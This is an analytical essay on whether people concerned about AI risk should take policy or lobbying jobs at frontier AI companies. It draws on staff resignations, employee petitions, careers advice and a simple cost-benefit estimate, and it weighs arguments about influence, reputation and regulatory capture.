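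The changes Miles Brundage describes at OpenAI are easier to trace to particular staff. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he writes that the teams he led started the company's program for having outsiders try to break its models and drove its first several system cards, the reports that describe a new model's tests and risks. SB 53 lets developers use a system card to meet one of its reporting duties, so a policy researcher's work made its way into law, though the account of who did it is Brundage's own. Google researchers had proposed similar "model cards" years earlier, so OpenAI might have published something like this without him.

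### When employees push back

OpenAI's reversal in Illinois is the most striking change in a company's position that employees seem to have helped cause. After staff complained, OpenAI gave up on the liability shield and endorsed SB 315. The complaints may not have been decisive, since OpenAI also had critics outside the company. The staff were complaining to the policy team, and it is unclear whether any of them worked in policy themselves.

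In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a former researcher there, describes how he tried and failed in 2026 to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch, and in his own time wrote a set of limits for government contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, but nobody evaluated his proposal and Google quietly signed. A Pentagon contract was probably much harder for Google to give up than a state bill was for OpenAI. Turner was also working well outside his job. A senior government affairs employee might have had more say over the contract, but might equally have been the person negotiating it.

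Many more employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement of July 28, 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. It didn't ask for a pause or endorse a particular bill. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The 2024 employee statement supporting SB 1047 had far fewer signers, but it asked for a specific law that some of their employers were fighting.

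The petition is poor evidence that staff persuaded their bosses, because a chief executive was among the signers. Thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. That is close to what the signers had asked for, but some of OpenAI's leaders evidently believed it already.

### What former staff say

Of the people who have left and explained why, Brundage had the job most similar to those discussed here. He joined OpenAI's policy team as a researcher, later ran policy research, and finally advised executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence. He left in October 2024 after more than six years at the company.

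Brundage wrote that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. He wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, because people rightly question policy ideas that come from industry. He also felt he had already told executives and the board most of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes a sceptic who took that last reason to mean he had realized they weren't listening. Brundage didn't say so himself, and OpenAI offered to support his independent work.

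He still recommended the company to most people who could get a job there. He valued his colleagues and the influence the work gave him, since light regulation left many important decisions to staff. In his farewell message he told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the cost of raising concerns. He thought that policy research, more often than safety or security work, was better done outside a company, but that OpenAI also needed some people inside "pushing for good policy stances". His advice therefore depends on the job. A researcher who joins a company gives up the freedom to publish and some credibility, but someone who wants to argue over the company's position on a bill has to work there.

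When Brundage left OpenAI, the economic research team in his group moved under the company's new chief economist. Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked on that research, left in 2025. His parting message, WIRED reported in December 2025, warned colleagues of a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. People close to the team told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work, and that the company had hired its first chief economist and widened the team's scope. These accounts could both be true, since a bigger team can still avoid awkward subjects. If WIRED's sources are right, even researchers, who seem to have the most discretion, lose some of it when their findings threaten the company's interests.

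Daniel Kokotajlo, a former AI governance researcher at OpenAI, and William Saunders, a former safety researcher there, criticized the company's opposition to SB 1047 in an open letter in August 2024. They wrote that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, then opposed it when there was an actual bill. OpenAI said they had mischaracterized its position. Both had resigned months before OpenAI announced its opposition, so they had not seen the policy team reach that decision.

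Most of those who resigned publicly in 2026 were researchers as well. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the colleagues who stayed as wanting to do right but feeling trapped, because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue but will be replaced by less conscientious people if they stop. Benton thinks that the technical means of restraining AI progress can be built, but that political will is lacking, as is protection from antitrust law for companies that agree to slow down together. These are policy problems, but Benton chose to work on them from outside the companies, arguing that the political will won't come while only the companies can see what is happening at the frontier.

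David Robinson's job at OpenAI was closer to policy. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). When he quit in October 2026 after three and a half years, he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems afterward "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson had more control over the company's written safety rules than a new policy hire could expect, and he still thought the company was far too careless. But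 his complaint was about how OpenAI builds and releases models, so it is weak evidence of whether someone could talk the company out of opposing a bill.

### Who can speak

Most employees can't criticize their company in public until they leave, and some couldn't even then. Since at least 2019, OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize it or lose equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. The public learned of this in May 2024 because Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI then dropped the requirement. Soon afterward, The Hill reported on a letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet.

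Some staff remain cautious about speaking publicly even when their bosses agree with them. On the first day of the 2026 petition, 267 of its 1,134 signers were anonymous (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Joshua Achiam, who had criticized OpenAI's subpoenas while working there, left in July 2026. In October OpenAI parted with three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Achiam responded that it mattered a lot what the information was. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but colleagues who couldn't see the evidence would still have noticed the departures.

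People who leave also choose how harshly to criticize the company in public. Obsolete points out that a harsh public exit puts pressure on a company but also discourages other safety-minded people from joining it. Someone who thinks the leadership can still be persuaded therefore has much more reason to leave politely than someone who has given up. Brundage's mild tone and Robinson's harsh one may partly reflect different guesses about whether persuasion could still work. It is also easier to speak out after selling valuable shares, as several online commenters said of Robinson.

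Policy staff's private successes mostly go unrecorded. If a government affairs lead persuades her boss not to fight a bill, the public sees only that the company took no position, and she can't claim credit without revealing what her boss had wanted to do. Private harm is just as hidden, since a lobbyist who gets a useful clause cut from a draft bill won't publicize it, and the legislators who cut it may not want to either.

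## What are the arguments for and against taking such a job?

People who disagree about these jobs mostly disagree about a few quantities, which a rough calculation can identify. In the earlier example of the former Senate aide, *A* is how much more she would add in the company job than the runner-up would, and *B* is what she would add in her best other job.

*A* has a good part and a bad part. Let *p* be how much likelier the company is to change its position on an important bill with her in the job than with the runner-up, and *G* the good that the change would do. Let *L* be the extra harm she does by making the rest of the company's lobbying more effective than the runner-up would. Then *A* = *pG* − *L*, and

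net effect = *pG* − *L* − *B*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is 100, *L* is 1 and *B* is 0.5. If *p* is 2%, the net effect is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and taking the job does good. If *p* is 1%, the net effect is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and she should turn it down. The break-even value of *p* is 1.5%.

Nobody can estimate *p* precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%. Over a hundred hires like her, that difference is a single changed position, which outsiders might never hear about. *L* is no easier to estimate, and raising it from 1 to 2 makes the first result negative too. She therefore can't use the calculation to decide whether to take the job, but she can use it to see what she would have to believe for the job to do net good.

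### How much she could change

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is careers advice for people who worry about an AI catastrophe, and its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". The nonprofit last revised it substantially in August 2024, the month OpenAI came out against SB 1047, so the advice predates most of the companies' lobbying on state laws.

80,000 Hours includes some governance research and advocacy roles on its list of company jobs that might do the most to reduce risk. Company staff get more information and better access to the people who would have to follow any policy they design. 80,000 Hours thinks governance staff often do useful work, and gives them some credit for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But it warns of a conflict of interest, because these staff are helping companies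 shape the rules for themselves and their competitors.

Dominik Hermle's July 2024 essay *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* is much more pessimistic, and he would presumably put *p* close to zero. Frontier models cost so much to train that the companies depend on investors and on the technology giants that supply their computing power. A company that seemed ready to hold back a finished model for reasons of conscience would lose that backing to a rival. The companies will therefore resist rules that could be very costly to them, or shape those rules to suit themselves. Executives can veto a policy proposal or cut the budget of the team behind it. They may not need to, because staff who want to keep their salaries, shares and future influence will avoid the fight. Hermle stresses that this can happen even if nobody on the team has bad intentions.

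Hermle predicted that companies would avoid publishing any proposal that could hurt their products, and this was partly right. But since then, Anthropic has spent money to support candidates who favor AI rules, and OpenAI has endorsed mandatory audits. Executives have convictions as well as obligations to investors, and a company that drops a public promise damages its standing with its staff and regulators.

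But the companies' proposals are weaker roughly where Hermle would expect. Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor Anthropic's draft bill gives the government a general power to block a release. A policy employee may have a fair chance of getting her company to accept an audit but almost no chance of getting it to accept a veto over its next product. If so, *p* is smallest for the bills where *G* is largest, and combining a high *p* from one kind of bill with a large *G* from another will make the estimate too high.

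One early policy adviser at OpenAI learned how hard it is to change an AI lab's strategy from inside. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a New Yorker account of Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer whom Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired in 2017. Hedley showed executives how OpenAI might avert a catastrophic arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. OpenAI was then a small nonprofit with much less money at stake than it has now. But Hedley was asking it to change its whole strategy, which is far more than asking a company to stay neutral on a state bill.

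80,000 Hours says that changing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, though it can be a bonus. It also advises people who do join to spend almost all their working time doing the job well, because colleagues listen more to criticism from a high performer. That advice is sensible for a security engineer but awkward for a lobbyist, who has to argue well for the company's positions, including bad ones, to earn the standing to object to them.

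### When a good reputation helps the company

In most industries, people who move from a campaign group to a corporate lobbying team are seen as having changed sides, or at best as lending the company a clean image. Hermle finds it strange that AI is different. AI companies recruit from safety groups, the recruits stay on good terms with their old colleagues, and many campaigners regard a company policy team as a dream job. Hermle argues that, as a result, proposals that serve the companies' interests get much less scrutiny than ordinary corporate lobbying would.

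This objection applies most to people like the aide. A legislator will discount what a hired lobbyist says about catastrophic risk, but may believe someone who was worried about it before any company paid her. Her concern therefore raises *L*, because it makes her more useful to the company with legislators, as well as *p*, because it makes her more likely than the runner-up to object inside the company.

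In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) tried to address part of this problem by saying publicly what he did and didn't endorse. He was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, not to work on policy. He wrote that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thought it plausible that he would push harder than Anthropic for some forms of AI regulation, though he didn't know the details of its policy work.

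Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely if he made clear that he spoke for himself. A policy employee would struggle to get equally useful terms, because her work is AI regulation and the same agreement would require approval for nearly everything she most wanted to say. Senators would also find it hard to separate her personal view of a bill from the company's position she had presented the week before.

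How much harm the lobbying does depends on what the company asks for. If its positions are mostly good, making its lobbying more effective does good, and *L* is negative. Opinions differ most about Anthropic, as they did over its amendments to SB 1047, partly because people disagree about how great the danger is. Someone who expects catastrophe unless governments step in soon will see a disclosure law as close to worthless, and perhaps as a way of delaying something better, while someone less worried can count the same law as progress.

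80,000 Hours suggests judging a company more by costly actions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, than by its statements or its employees' opinions. Employees' opinions are less informative because, although most employees are honest about what they think, a company tends to employ people who believe in it. 80,000 Hours also separates jobs that are probably useful at any company, such as protecting models from theft, from jobs whose value depends on the company being responsible. It puts communications firmly in the second group, and policy communications and most lobbying presumably belong there too.

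Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't treat this as decisive, because he thinks that some people he knows who worry about AI safety are right to work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful. This seems correct for his examples, but they are people working on safety, who can do their jobs well without making the institution's harmful activities more effective, whereas a lobbyist whose company is fighting a good bill often can't.

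### If someone else would take the job anyway

People often defend working for a company they disagree with by arguing that it will fill the job anyway. 80,000 Hours considers this argument weak. A company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up would. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case taking the job increases the amount of work that gets done. Even if someone else would do the same harm, there is a common-sense moral case for not doing it oneself.

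The point about scarce talent is weaker for lobbyists than for engineers, since thousands of lobbyists already work on AI. This leads to probably the best argument for taking the job. A company chooses lobbyists for their skill and connections, so the runner-up is likely to be nearly as good at lobbying. But it has no particular reason to choose people who worry about catastrophe, so the runner-up may not. The aide would therefore make very little difference to how well the company lobbies, and rather more to whether anyone in the meeting objects to a bad idea.

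The argument fails if the company hired her for her reputation, because then the runner-up can't do the same harm. It also fails if the company screens out people who are likely to object, since anyone who gets through will resemble the runner-up more than she supposes. She can partly test this before accepting by asking when the policy team last talked executives out of a position, what happened to the people who tried, and whether she may decline to work on a bill. Vague answers would be a bad sign, though some of the best examples may be confidential.

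Many refusals together may also have an effect that the estimate leaves out because it is calculated for one candidate at a time. One refusal delays the company's hiring by a few weeks. If nearly everyone well respected in AI safety refused, legislators would notice that the company could no longer find such people to speak for it. Someone might turn down the job to help establish a norm of refusing, even if her own refusal changed nothing. But if only the most scrupulous people refuse, the companies end up with less scrupulous policy teams and lose little credibility in Washington, because most officials there have never heard of the people who refused.

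### Whether she would keep objecting

An employee who starts with a reasonable chance of changing something may lose it over time. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against working at these companies because the people around employees change their minds, for reasons the employees wouldn't have accepted before they joined. Pay packages also often reward people for staying, and some employees leave later than they think they should. A lobbyist who holds shares in her employer also has a personal stake in the bills she discusses with officials.

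Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, describes this kind of self-deception in his own career. In his letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Transformer, October 2026), he writes that he used to play down his colleagues' warnings because he loved his research and couldn't face the thought that it might do harm. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a few weeks earlier, on an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among staff there. Coxon said they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to make their own work as safe as possible. A policy employee who thinks this way might polish the company's comments on a bill and never ask whether the company should be opposing the bill at all.

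80,000 Hours advises people who take these jobs to keep friends outside the company, save enough money to leave, and notice if the job changes into one they wouldn't have accepted. Carlsmith planned similar precautions, and said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He also declined to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since they might persuade him with good arguments. That is reasonable, but it makes distorted judgment hard to detect, because someone whose judgment has been distorted will usually think she was persuaded by good arguments.

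The estimate leaves out the benefit of the experience itself. If the aide spends two years at a company and then returns to government, she will know how the companies make decisions and which of their objections to take seriously. 80,000 Hours considers the companies among the best places to gain experience for a career in AI safety, but cautions that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of hiring someone from a company, especially if she still owns its shares.

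### The best other job

Several writers think people worried about AI undervalue the alternatives to company jobs. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that the AI safety field puts too much effort into good relations with the companies and too little into holding them publicly to account. Ideally it would do some of each, but in practice people follow their own incentives, which favor the companies. Douglas notes that Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field, once made one of its biggest grants to get a seat on OpenAI's board, but has never directly funded advocacy for a pause. Some people reportedly apply to safety fellowships mainly as a fast track to a company job, and others worry about antagonizing Anthropic.

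If Douglas is right, another person applying pressure from outside does more good than another person inside, and *B* is higher than most candidates assume. But much of the evidence is Douglas's impression of a small community, and it mostly concerns researchers and funders. The careers advice also comes from within that community. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This is the kind of tie Douglas has in mind, though it doesn't seem to have distorted the advice much, since the advice is still critical of the companies.

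She could also work inside a government or international body instead of a company. According to *the invisible side of ai governance*, the field gives too little attention to quiet work in ministers' offices, national institutions and international bodies because press statements and open letters are much more visible. For a former Senate aide, this may be the most realistic alternative. 80,000 Hours recommends government bodies such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and notes that they struggle to match the companies' pay. Her contribution there should therefore be larger, since the runner-up for the post is likely to be weaker than the runner-up at a company.

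Bengio asks people who put safety first to leave the companies. He addresses his letter to researchers and acknowledges real reasons to stay, above all insiders' information and resources. He also has his own organization to staff, LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, which has commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. His argument applies less directly to a lobbyist, who can't move her work to a safer kind of AI. But he also doubts that enough regulation will arrive in time, even while the companies ask for it. If he is right about that, changing a company's position on a bill is worth less than it appears, and so is much of the policy work she could do elsewhere.

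Carlsmith considers the related argument that people who want to restrain AI development should work outside the companies, because the companies will resist restraint. He replies that a company is well placed to do things that make restraint easier, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, setting an example in testing its models, and supporting appropriate regulation. This is the nearest he comes to a case for joining a policy team, and it holds only if the company does these things and the new hire would make it do them more often than the runner-up would. He also concedes that Anthropic may already employ too large a share of the people who worry about AI safety, and that he is adding to the problem.

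### The opposite accusation

Other critics think safety-minded policy teams get too much regulation passed. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry they were meant to restrain. He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Amodei replied that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

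Alexander thinks the general claim that AI companies invent dangers to get their rivals banned is clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also points out that Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology.

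This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but not that the rules are fair. People who sincerely want regulation can still prefer the version their own company finds easiest to follow. Anthropic had published a safety framework two years before SB 53 required one, so it had less to do to comply than a large rival starting from nothing. But Anthropic also complained that the RAISE Act's fines could hurt smaller companies, which would be odd if it were trying to crush them.

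Critics who make the regulatory capture charge must believe that policy staff have real influence, at least over lawmakers, because a rule can't hurt a rival until someone gets it passed. Those who blame safety-minded employees for steering the company must believe that these employees also influence their employer. In terms of the estimate, these critics think *p* is large and *G* is negative, so they can't also dismiss the staff as powerless.

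A more cynical version of the charge is that executives may want rules that hurt competitors, and hire sincere people because lawmakers trust them. A staff member could then do a lot to help the company get what it asks for, while having almost no say in what that is.
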